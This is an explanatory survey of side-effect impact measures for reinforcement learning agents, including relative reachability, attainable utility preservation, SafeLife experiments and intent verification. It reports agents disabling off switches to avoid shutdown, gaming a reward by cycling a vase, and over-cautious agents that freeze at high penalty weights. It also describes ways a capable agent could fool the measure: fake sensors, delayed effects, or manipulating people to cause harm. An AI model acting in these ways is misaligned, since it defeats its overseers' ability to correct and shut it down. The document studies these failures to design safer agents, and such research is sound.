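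In its plain form, this comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact right after that action. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent receives no penalty for it.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The agent makes one forecast from the state its action produced and another from the state that inaction would have produced. Krakovna and colleagues then replace the reachability of each state $s$ with an average over the whole forecast:

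$$RV_s(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(x_k; s)$$

where $x_k$ is the state $k$ steps after $x$ if the agent does nothing, and γ is a second discount. If γ is 0.99, the loss of a state two steps from now counts for 98% of an immediate loss, and one a hundred steps away for 37%. Turner and colleagues compared the two forecasts at a single later step, the ninth in their experiments, which is easier to calculate but ignores anything that happens afterwards.

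### What the grid worlds showed

In a third test, taken from an earlier set of DeepMind grid worlds, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest route requires pushing the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route requires pushing it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Krakovna and colleagues trained an agent for 10,000 runs on each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They also tried attainable utility, which tracks how well the agent could pursue other goals. The table lists the tests that each combination failed.

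| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; also vase belt if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi belt | Vase belt, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi belt | Vase belt, though one version sometimes passed | None |

Unreachability fails the box test with every baseline. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the far side and cannot restore the original arrangement. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one however heavily the penalty is weighted.

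Unreachability's success on the sushi belt with the starting-state baseline is misleading, because it might lead a designer to think the starting state is a safe baseline. The belt never runs backwards, so the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, and the penalty stays at its maximum of 1. The agent therefore loses λ in reward at every step until it reaches the goal, and a higher λ would only give it more reason to hurry. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called the result an artifact of the grid world.

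Turner and colleagues saw the same two failures in their own tests with attainable utility. Their agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state. When the baseline was inaction from the start, it rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt.

A fourth test gives the agent an off switch, which it can disable to avoid being shut down before it reaches the goal. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the versions of relative reachability that penalise only losses disabled the switch, since an agent that stays on can reach more states. The versions that also penalise gains left the switch alone, but they had put the vase back on the belt in an earlier test. No version with that baseline passed all four tests. Krakovna and colleagues could not run their stepwise version in this grid world, but Turner and colleagues penalised their own stepwise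 agent for both gains and losses, and it accepted shutdown. Penalising gains also makes a measure less lenient, because it can hinder the agent from making improvements that people want.

### When undoing is the right thing to do

The 2019 results favoured the stepwise baseline, but Krakovna soon turned against it. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The baseline then includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to prevent the break.

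*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming case. A car accelerates along a straight road. If the agent then does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. Braking now departs from the baseline, so it probably carries a penalty. A high λ might stop the agent from setting off at all, but once the car is moving, a higher λ only makes braking less attractive.

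Using the no-op as the point of comparison causes a related false negative when the agent drives a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

Closing the door and braking are both useful forms of offsetting. Krakovna therefore went back to inaction from the start as the baseline, which allows offsetting, and proposed using the task reward to protect the rescued vase. The original reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt was badly designed anyway. In an early version of the grid world, the agent had repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward.

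Suppose the agent instead earns 1 for each step on which the vase is intact, and an intact vase has a measured impact of 0.05 per step. The agent will then leave the vase safe at any λ below 20, so λ can have a usable setting, which it couldn't under the old reward.

Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, doubted that designers could write a reward that accounted for all the effects of a bigger job. A cure for cancer would let people live longer and have many other effects, and if the reward left those out, the agent would have a reason to undo them. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and didn't have a good answer. One possible fix is to restart the baseline each time the agent completes a task, but Krakovna thought such fixes felt "a bit hacky".

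### Other people's choices

People react to what an agent does, and a designer has to decide whether those reactions count as the agent's impact. Turner described the resulting dilemma in 2018. Suppose the agent moves a vase a little to the left, and a person who can now reach it decides to break it. If the impact measure penalizes the agent for everything that would not have happened without it, that includes the person's decision, so the agent has a reason to stop people from making such decisions at all. Turner called such an agent clingy because it prevents others from changing the existing state of the world.

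Turner then worked out a comparison that leaves people's own choices out of the penalty. This removes the agent's reason to restrain people, but it lets the agent get around the measure by threatening or persuading somebody else to do the damage. Turner saw no way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for private reasons, except by judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

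The first danger may be smaller than it looks, since preventing people from acting is itself a large change to the world. The second is hard to avoid with a stepwise baseline. Unless the rollouts predict how people will respond, anything the agent persuades someone to do becomes part of the default before it happens, so it goes unpenalized. Raising λ doesn't help, because it increases the penalty on the agent's direct actions and so makes acting through other people more attractive by comparison.

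### After the grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues presented relative reachability as a proof of concept, and its exact form does not scale beyond small grid worlds because the agent has to compute how reachable every state is from every other. Thirty vases that can each be intact or broken give more than a billion states, and more than a billion billion pairs of states. The 2019 experiments also gave the agent a perfect forecast of what would happen if it did nothing, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

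Later researchers kept comparing an agent's options with those it would have had by default. Turner's attainable utility preservation uses a limited set of goals instead of every possible state, and keeps the stepwise baseline that Krakovna abandoned. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes research on side effects as penalising departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent does nothing. It also discusses a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to use an agent that always hands the decision to a human as the reference point. This would be a much better default than inaction for an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means letting go of the wheel.

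## Attainable utility preservation in grid worlds and SafeLife

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner introduced in 2018, tracks how well an agent could still do at goals other than its own, whereas relative reachability tracks which states the agent can still bring about. Researchers have probably run more experiments on attainable utility preservation than on any other impact measure. The experiments began in grid worlds with a few dozen states and moved in 2020 to SafeLife, a game with billions of states.

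### Impact as a change in ability

In *Towards a new impact measure*, Turner argued that earlier researchers had wrongly looked for impact in features such as the positions of objects or the values of chosen variables. People call an event a bad impact when it leaves them less able to achieve their goals, and Turner broadened this idea by defining impact as any change in that ability. Painting a few cars pink has little impact because the painter can still do nearly everything else, but filling the universe with pink cars has an enormous impact because it leaves nothing for any other purpose.

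An agent can lose ability by using up time, energy or materials, and gain it, for example, by acquiring money or computing power, which help with nearly every goal. Turner's measure penalises both. An agent could therefore speed up one program with little penalty, but inventing a general method that speeds up most programs would count as a large impact, even if its designers would have welcomed it.

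Ideally, the measure would track what people can achieve. Turner thought this was too complicated to work out and used the agent's own abilities instead, which also seemed to produce better behaviour.

The calculation relies on Q-values, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. The Q-value $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent would collect under a reward function $R$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did as well as it could, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which need not have anything to do with the task. In the 2019 version by Turner and colleagues, the penalty for an action is

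$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

where ∅ is the no-op. The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, I(s,a), \qquad \text{where } I(s,a) = \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The sum in the denominator is the scaling term. It cancels out the size of the auxiliary rewards, which is arbitrary. Without it, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would also multiply the penalty by ten, although the agent's abilities would be the same.

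Suppose a robot has to get past a box, and its designers have given it three auxiliary goals. The table shows invented Q-values for each action.

| Action | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the box aside | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Push the box into a corner | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 |

Pushing the box aside makes goal A a little harder and goal C a little easier, and both changes count toward the penalty. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the robot loses 0.067 of reward for pushing the box aside and 0.335 for pushing it into the corner. The corner route would have to earn about 0.27 more reward to be worth taking.

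### Why useful action always has some impact

The 2018 version instead measured impact in units of one paperclip, and Turner had designers gradually raise the agent's budget in the same units. The agent re-estimated the unit at every step and kept the smallest non-zero value it had found, because too large a unit would make other impacts look small. If the agent expected an action to inflate the unit, the action received a penalty of 1.01, slightly more than all the reward the agent could ever earn.

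The same penalty works as an emergency stop. If the unit is zero, every action except the no-op receives a penalty of 1.01, so the agent does nothing. Turner imagined an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. It could undo anything, so making a paperclip would not change what it could achieve. The unit would therefore be zero, and the agent would stop. Turner called this result trivial and did not think the measure would generally behave this way.

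The post's first theorem, "no free attainable utility", is more informative about leniency. Let $u_A$ be the agent's own goal and $h$ the history so far. If

$$Q_{u_A}(h,a) \neq Q_{u_A}(h,\varnothing)$$

then some other goal $u$ exists for which

$$Q_u(h,a) \neq Q_u(h,\varnothing)$$

An agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal, $u_A$, without changing its ability to achieve at least one other goal. Suppose an action improves the agent's prospects for $u_A$. Compared with waiting, the action must raise the probability of some outcome that $u_A$ scores highly. Other goals also score that outcome highly, so the agent's prospects for those goals improve too. A similar argument applies to actions that worsen the agent's prospects.

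Turner saw this as a safety property, because an agent cannot pursue its goal and escape the penalty entirely. But it applies equally to an agent doing what its designers want. Unless doing nothing is already the best way to achieve the goal, every plan that achieves it as well as possible has some impact, so a high enough penalty weight can always stop the agent from following that plan. Under another measure, a useful plan might have no impact, and then the penalty could not stop it at any weight.

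The theorem does not show that useful plans have less impact than harmful ones, or a better ratio of reward to impact, and a usable range of λ depends on that ratio. It also assumes that the measure includes every goal a computer could evaluate, with more weight on goals that take less code to describe. No real computer could add all of those up, so working versions use a short list of goals, and an action may affect none of them.

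### Five grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the measure in five small worlds. In four of them, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. On the way, it might push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, or block a pallet on its way to somebody. In the fifth, the agent earns 1 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back on the belt. Each run lasts at most 20 steps.

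Each side effect lowered the agent's score by 2 points, but the agent never saw this deduction. Finishing the task without a side effect scored 1, doing nothing scored 0, and finishing with one side effect scored −1.

Each trial used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. These functions contain no information about crates or vases. The agent learned their Q-values over 6,000 practice runs, moving at random for the first 4,000. The table compares the full measure with altered versions.

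| Agent | Difference from the full measure | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full measure | None | None |
| Ordinary learner | No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| One-step version | No forecast of later effects | Off switch |
| Starting-state version | Compares with the start of the run | Off switch, pallet |
| Inaction version | Compares with never having acted | Vase |
| Losses-only version | Ignores gains in ability | Off switch |
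| Relative reachability | Counts lost states, compared with never having acted | Off switch, vase |

The off switch shows why the forecast matters. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step. At the discount used in these tests, 0.996, staying on indefinitely is worth 250. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting reduces the value it can attain by only 1. Comparing the two actions immediately therefore gives disabling the switch a penalty of 1, before scaling. If the agent instead forecasts that it will keep waiting until the shutdown has happened, the penalty is about 250.

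The table does not show that attainable utility is better to measure than reachability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. They saw a clearer advantage in needing less computation, since their agent learns only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal.

An earlier test in the 2018 post showed a kind of over-caution that the table does not cover. The agent had to cross a dog's path without running the dog over. It waited until it had almost run out of time, because entering the path earlier and then stopping there would have had an impact. Turner's measure makes an agent avoid plans that would be harmful to interrupt, even when the completed plan is harmless. This is useful if somebody may switch the agent off halfway, but it could also make the agent reluctant to begin surgery, which is unsafe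 to abandon partway through.

### Changing λ and the auxiliary goals

In the crate world, the agent began to have side effects when λ was small. In every world with a goal square, Turner and colleagues found a sharp limit at λ = 1, above which the agent never reached the goal.

The limit follows from the formula. Reaching the goal ends the run, and afterwards the agent can achieve nothing, so its Q-value for every auxiliary goal drops to zero. The penalty is then the sum of the Q-values it would have had by waiting. The scaling term is the same sum, so the scaled penalty is 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1 − λ for finishing. When λ is above 1, this is less than it would get for standing still.

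In the box example, suppose the corner route earns 1 and the slightly longer route earns 0.99. After subtracting penalties, including the one for ending the run, the corner route totals 1 − 1.5λ and the longer one 0.99 − 1.1λ. The robot takes the longer route when λ is between 0.025 and 0.9, a wide usable range. Above 0.9 it stays where it is, mostly because of the penalty for ending the run and only slightly because of the box.

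A known upper limit partly answers Armstrong and Levinstein's objection that nobody knows where to start lowering the weight, because a designer in these worlds can start at 1. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2019 that one can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes this work and repeats the advice without "seemingly". However, the limit of 1 depends on the reward being 1 and on the task ending in a state where the agent can do nothing more. A robot that cleans the same building every day has no such final state, so its designers would have to find the limit some other way.

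No value of λ let the one-step version pass all five tests. It left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at those values it never reached the goal in the crate, person and pallet worlds. It probably accepted shutdown only because the goal was no longer worth reaching. Lowering λ could not have fixed this, but adding the forecast did.

The discount on future auxiliary rewards also affects how strict the measure is. With a heavy discount, the agent's Q-values depend mainly on its immediate surroundings, so even a single step changes them noticeably and incurs a penalty. The best discount factor in the crate world was about 0.996. With factors closer to 1, the Q-values took longer to learn and performance fell.

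More auxiliary goals reduced side effects without hurting the task, and about five were enough for good results, which surprised Turner and colleagues. If ability at one goal had little to do with ability at another, a designer might need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate. Five would be enough if most goals depend on the same abilities, such as moving around and putting objects where they are needed. Turner had guessed in 2018 that the choice of goals hardly matters because all of them depend on the agent's power.

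### SafeLife

Five goals might be enough for a few dozen states but not for a realistic world. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, a game based on John Conway's Game of Life. Each square on a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live square dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. These rules produce patterns that stay still, oscillate or spread across the board.

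The agent walks around the grid, creating and removing live cells. In some levels it earns points for building patterns on blue squares, and in others for removing red cells. The board also contains green patterns, which don't affect its score and can be destroyed by a single misplaced cell. Some levels include spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the board run for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes. They also run a copy of the level in which the agent never acts, and compare where the green cells tend to be in each. The score is roughly how much the cells would have to be shifted to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a green cell a short way adds little to the score, while destroying it adds the full penalty for that cell.

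*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives an example in which an agent places a single cell beside a green pattern, and the pattern dies out a few steps later. This destroys four of the board's seven green cells, so the side effect score is 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent scores 0 if it leaves all the green cells alone and 1 if it destroys them all.

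Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. They also tried a penalty of λ for each cell, excluding goal squares, that differed from its starting state. The results show how a crude penalty behaves as it gets stricter, although this penalty is not attainable utility preservation.

| λ | Building on a still board: task done | Green damage | Removing cells near spawners: task done | Green damage | Yellow change |
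|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.35 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.33 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.21 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 0.13 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On the still board, a penalty with λ = 1 reduced green damage by 40% and task performance by about an eighth. Wainwright and Eckersley considered this a good trade-off, though the agent was still far from safe. The same penalty did much worse near spawners. The agent's yellow damage score was 0.91, meaning it had nearly wiped out the yellow cells, whereas noise alone gives a score of about 0.1 when nobody touches them. Because the penalty counted new yellow cells as departures from the starting state, the agent spent almost all of its 1,000 allowed steps clearing them away. With λ at 1.5, the agent left everything alone and did not do its task.

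In a third kind of level, the agent only had to find the exit. It succeeded in 64% of runs without a penalty, but in only 6.7% with λ at just 0.1, and it did as much green damage as it did without the penalty. This was partly because the agent had no memory and easily got stuck walking in loops.

The starting-state baseline had already caused similar problems in the grid worlds. Wainwright and Eckersley called relative reachability and attainable utility preservation more promising, but thought both needed more research before anyone could use them in a world this large.

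### One learned goal

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They could no longer give every state a random reward, because an agent would need too much practice to learn how to collect it, so they used a single auxiliary reward produced by a neural network.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. The researchers then trained a network to compress each picture of the board into one number and reconstruct the picture from that number. The number became the auxiliary reward. Nobody chose what it should represent, and its meaning is unclear. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward, and then 3.9 million steps learning the game with the penalty in place.

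During those 3.9 million steps, the researchers raised the penalty weight λ from 0.001 to 0.1. An agent that faces a heavy penalty before it knows how to play learns to avoid it by doing nothing, and may never learn the task. Starting with a light penalty gives the agent time to learn the task and then find a way to do it with fewer side effects. The drawback is that a half-trained agent does damage, which is acceptable in a game but not in a factory or a hospital. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their method does nothing to prevent damaging mistakes during training.

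The SafeLife penalty also drops the scaling term and averages over the auxiliary goals, so its λ of 0.1 cannot be compared with the 0.67 used in the grid worlds. The table compares the penalised agent with a PPO agent trained only on the task reward.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
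| Building, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building near spawners | 11% higher | 39% |

The penalty clearly reduced reward on only one task, the one with boards crowded with green cells. The penalised agent also took longer there, averaging about 780 steps compared with 472 for the unpenalised agent, because an agent on a crowded board has to take more detours to avoid damage. Wainwright and Eckersley had expected this kind of trade-off on every task.

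It is less obvious why a penalty would increase reward. These agents played imperfectly, so they could still improve, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have worked as a hint that helped them learn faster. If so, the extra reward might disappear with a better learning algorithm, and the penalty might then turn out to reduce reward, an effect that poor play had hidden.

The researchers also trained an agent with the crude penalty on departures from the starting state. It earned less reward than the attainable-utility agent on every still-board task, though it had fewer side effects on two of them. Near spawners, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

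Part of the difference is that attainable utility preservation is lenient about changes the agent can undo. If an agent can get from one state to another in $k$ steps, and back in at most $k$ steps, the move can change its attainable utility for a reward between 0 and 1 by no more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount. At SafeLife's discount of 0.97, the limit is 1 for a move the agent can reverse in a single step and about 8.8 for one that takes ten. An irreversible change can cost up to 33. The agent can therefore push a crate out of its way and pay little, whereas under the crude penalty it pays for every square that changes until it puts the crate back.

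### How sensitive the SafeLife results are

Turner and colleagues varied the final value of λ on the building task with few green cells. The agent worked well at 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving entirely at 1 and 5. They did not test values below 0.1, so the lenient end of the usable range is unknown.

They had chosen 0.1 using this task alone and then applied it to the other three. A designer would have to work in a similar way, tuning a penalty in one place and relying on it in another. The value carried over reasonably well, since side effects fell on every task. But the reduction ranged from a quarter to almost three quarters, and the designer would not have known in advance how large it would be.

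Adding auxiliary goals made the agent perform worse in SafeLife, although it had helped in the grid worlds. The agent did well with one learned goal and poorly with four or eight. Compressing the board into more than one number also tended to increase side effects. Turner and colleagues showed that the more detailed goals were harder to learn, so the agent may have been calculating its penalty from bad estimates. They did not have a full explanation, and Turner listed this among several open questions in a post about the paper.

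How the single goal was made also mattered. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random weighting of the picture, side effects fell only slightly on three of the four tasks. So a goal can protect green cells without having anything to do with them, but some uninformative goals protect them much better than others.

Results also varied with the levels. In the main comparison, the penalised agent's side effects on the easier building task were 28% of the unpenalised agent's. In the tests of different settings, which used newly generated levels, the same configuration's side effects on that task were slightly more than half of the unpenalised agent's. The researchers ran most comparisons on four sets of eight levels and tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. When they gave the agent a new level for every run, one version still reduced side effects substantially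 without losing reward.

The method did not add much training time. A penalised agent took about 8 hours of GPU time to train, compared with 6 for an unpenalised one, and most of the extra time went to learning the auxiliary goal.

### Competence and side effects

Burden and colleagues tested whether more skilful agents make less mess even without an impact penalty. They trained SafeLife agents for different lengths of time, using PPO and an older algorithm called DQN (deep Q-network), and ran each agent on 13,000 levels of varying difficulty. An agent passed a level if it filled more than half of the blue squares and reached the exit in time.

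| Agent | Levels passed | Average reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 30% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 68% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 68% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 71% | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Learning to play at all made a large difference compared with acting at random. After that, more training raised reward but did not reliably reduce side effects. The DQN agent with the least training had the fewest side effects, but it failed 96% of its levels. Experiments on impact measures need to report task performance as well, because this agent would look best on side effects alone.

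For PPO agents, side effects were low when the agent earned almost nothing, rose until it earned about 40% of the available reward, and then fell. Runs with full reward had very few. Burden and colleagues suggest that an agent does the most damage when it only partly knows what to do. An agent stuck in a corner harms nothing, and one that knows exactly what to do goes straight to the exit. Easier levels also tend to be short and to give full reward, so some of the pattern may come from the levels rather than the agent's skill.

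If the pattern holds more widely, designers should consider it when interpreting experiments with λ, because a penalty that makes the task harder to learn could leave an agent half-competent, which is when these agents did the most damage. In Wainwright and Eckersley's exit-finding levels, a small penalty ruined the agent's performance and left its side effects as high as before.

### What the games leave out

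Small worlds are good for exposing faults in an impact measure. If a measure makes an agent put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, it has a design error, and no more realistic test is needed to show that. Passing the same tests is weaker evidence that a measure works. In the 2018 post, Turner repeated a critic's comparison with trying to prove that a theoretically perfect intelligence is intelligent by having it play tic-tac-toe, but still thought the results supported the basic reasoning.

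SafeLife addressed part of this criticism because its levels were large, random and full of opportunities for damage. But its agents were far less capable than current ones. They were small networks that learned one game from scratch through millions of steps of trial and error, and they could not have read a description of the penalty or looked for ways around it. Their side effects were accidental, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the measure would restrain an agent that could do better by evading it.

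SafeLife also keeps effects close to the agent, which changes the board by touching adjacent squares. If it wrecks something nearby, its own options usually change too. Turner and colleagues warned that an agent might have distant effects that do not appear in its auxiliary Q-values. For example, an agent might harm a stranger by sending an email without changing its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. They also noted that some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing.

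*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training AI systems to protect those in their care, raises a related concern that attainable utility preservation protects only the agent's own options. In the grid worlds, this was enough to protect the person in the agent's path because bumping into them changed what the agent could do. It would be less reliable where an agent can harm people without losing anything itself.

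No independent replication of the SafeLife results seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but researchers still use attainable utility preservation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the measure and replaces its fixed λ with one that adjusts while the agent runs.

Turner was pleased that the method had scaled with less engineering than expected, since some people had thought it would become impractical in large environments. Even so, Turner remained somewhat pessimistic about using an impact penalty directly on an AI with general, human-level abilities. The 2018 post had described several ways a capable agent could keep its measured impact low while changing a great deal. For example, the agent could build a device that showed it whatever would make its attainable utilities appear unchanged, or it could delay the effects until the measure no longer counted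 them.

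## Intent verification and the argument that strictness proves little

A capable agent might find ways to lower its measured impact without lowering its real effect on the world. Turner's 2018 post on attainable utility preservation therefore proposed an extra check on the agent's actions, called intent verification. In the comments, Turner argued that designers who have a check that blocks too much have already done the harder part, since they can relax it later. A commenter who posts as ofer replied with the example of a filter that blocks all harm at its strictest setting but isn't useful at any setting. This objection applies to any impact measure.

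### Checking that each action helps the goal

An agent working towards a goal should act only when acting brings the goal closer than waiting would. An action that merely makes the impact measure read lower doesn't bring the goal closer, so Turner hoped to catch such actions by testing whether each one helps. In the simplest version, the agent may take action $a$ only if

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,a) > Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,\varnothing)$$

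As before, $u_A$ is the agent's own goal, $h$ is the history so far and ∅ is the no-op. The epoch is the period over which the agent plans; Turner's example is a hundred years. Each side of the inequality is the best result for $u_A$ that the agent could expect by the end of the epoch if it took that side's action and then pursued $u_A$ with no impact penalty.

The test depends on using a pure maximiser, which is an agent with no impact penalty. Lowering the penalty does not help such an agent, so an action that does nothing else scores no better than waiting. If the test used the penalised agent instead, the same action would seem helpful, because a lower penalty would leave that agent free to do more.

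An action that fails intent verification receives the prohibitive penalty of 1.01. Actions that pass still incur the ordinary impact penalty. That penalty has to stop the agent from taking power, because power helps with almost any goal, so actions that gain it easily pass intent verification.

The test works best when actions are small. If an action is as large as "go to the store and buy food", the agent can include something unhelpful in it and still pass because the action helps overall. For large actions, Turner suggested a stricter rule that allows only what a pure maximiser would rank best or nearly best. The agent would follow the pure maximiser's plan until its impact became too great. Turner granted that even the simple version might be too strict, but preferred that to one that was too lax.

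Turner relied on this check to argue that the agent would have no reason to offset its effects in advance or to restrain other people. He also thought it was the most likely route to a formal proof ruling out the known failures. But the post listed as an open question whether the simple version was enough.

### A paperclip in five actions

ofer's objection concerns work that takes several steps. Suppose the agent's goal is to make paperclips, and at step 11 it could start one that takes five actions, say fetching wire, cutting it and making three bends. Intent verification compares fetching the wire with doing nothing, and assumes that a pure maximiser takes over at step 12. A pure maximiser may have something better to do than finish one paperclip. If it would turn to gaining power and leave the wire on the bench, fetching the wire achieved nothing, and the filter blocks it.

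As an invented example, suppose the epoch ends at step 1,000, and a pure maximiser would spend 100 steps taking over some factories and then make 50 paperclips per step.

| Action at step 11 | Paperclips by step 1,000 | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 44,450 | 0 |
| Fetch wire for a new paperclip | 44,450 | 0 |
| Make the last bend in a nearly finished paperclip | 44,451 | 1 |
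| Begin taking over the factories | 44,500 | 50 |
| Do something that only lowers measured impact | 44,450 | 0 |

Finishing the new paperclip would delay the takeover by four steps, losing 200 paperclips to gain one, so the pure maximiser abandons the wire. The filter would let the agent make the last bend, but it forbids fetching the wire, so the agent never gets that far. The filter also permits the takeover, but the impact penalty should then block it, which leaves the agent with nothing to do.

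No threshold on gain can let the agent fetch the wire while blocking the action that only lowers measured impact, because both actions have a gain of exactly zero. Under Turner's tighter rule, which allows only the best action, the agent may only begin the takeover, and the impact penalty blocks that. A more lenient rule, which allows any action that does no worse than waiting, lets the agent fetch the wire but also allows the action that only lowers measured impact, which Turner designed the filter to block.

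The example depends on the wire being worthless to the pure maximiser. If the factories could use it, fetching it might gain a hundredth of a paperclip, which would be enough to pass a rule that accepts any gain, however small. But another commenter objected that an action could help slightly with the goal while mostly serving some other end. Turner replied that such an action would probably help less than the most helpful one. That reply supports the tighter rule, which in this example permits only the takeover.

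Larger actions would also get the agent past the filter. If "make a paperclip" is a single action, that action gains one paperclip and passes, so an agent with Turner's one-signal paperclip device would never face ofer's problem. But Turner wanted small actions because large ones can conceal unhelpful behaviour. Dividing the work finely enough to expose that behaviour also creates more steps that achieve nothing by themselves.

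### Whether stopping harm is the harder half

Turner replied that too many false positives would be good news. The filter would already stop harmful behaviour, which seemed the harder problem, and the designers would only have to make it "a little more lenient". Turner suspected, but wasn't sure, that the filter didn't block too much.

Turner also thought the agent might repeat only the opening of a pure maximiser's plan, in which it does what people want in order to please them. ofer answered that a plan that begins with an unsafe attempt to gain power has no safe opening to repeat. With the numbers above, an agent that followed the best plan for five steps would have slightly advanced its takeover of the factories without producing any paperclips. Turner said it might be possible to stop before the agent had completed any step towards power, but called all of this speculation.

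Whether stopping harm is the harder half of the problem depends partly on what people want AI for. A comment that Turner reproduced in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* describes the situation in which low impact would be most valuable. People would already be able to build an AI that could quickly transform the world, but would all have decided not to, and would mainly worry about doing it by accident. The commenter thought this situation was coherent enough to plan for, but unlikely. If people instead want AI to help them through a period of rapid change, an agent that avoids harm but does very little else solves less than half of their problem.

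### A filter that accepts actions at random

ofer then gave a counterexample to the idea that leniency is easy to add. Imagine a filter that draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each action and accepts the action if the number is greater than a threshold $x$. At $x = 1$ it blocks everything, so it stops all harmful behaviour and has a great many false positives. By Turner's reasoning, the designers should now only have to make it more lenient. But lowering $x$ lets useful and harmful actions through at the same rate, $1 - x$, and no setting makes the filter useful.

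A short calculation confirms this. Suppose a share $p$ of the actions an agent proposes are useful and worth $G$ each, and the rest are harmful and cost $H$ each. If a filter passes a share $g$ of the useful actions and a share $b$ of the harmful ones, the average worth of a proposed action is

$$p\,g\,G - (1-p)\,b\,H$$

For the random filter, $g$ and $b$ are both $1 - x$, so this becomes

$$(1-x)\,\big[\,pG - (1-p)H\,\big]$$

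The expression in brackets is the average worth of the agent's actions with no filter. If it is positive, the filter only loses some of that worth. If it is negative, the designers do best to set $x$ to 1, which amounts to switching the agent off. The random filter therefore never does better than both running the agent unfiltered and switching it off.

For comparison, a hypothetical filter that can partly tell harmful actions from useful ones might score each harmful action with one random number, score each useful action with the highest of ten such numbers, and accept any action that scores above $x$. It would accept $1 - x$ of the harmful actions, as the random filter does, but $1 - x^{10}$ of the useful ones. The table assumes that 99% of proposed actions are useful, with a value of 1 each, and that the rest are harmful, with a value of −100 each.

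| Threshold $x$ | Random filter: useful and harmful actions passed | Average worth | Discriminating filter: useful actions passed | Harmful actions passed | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.01 | 100% | 100% | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −0.005 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.49 |
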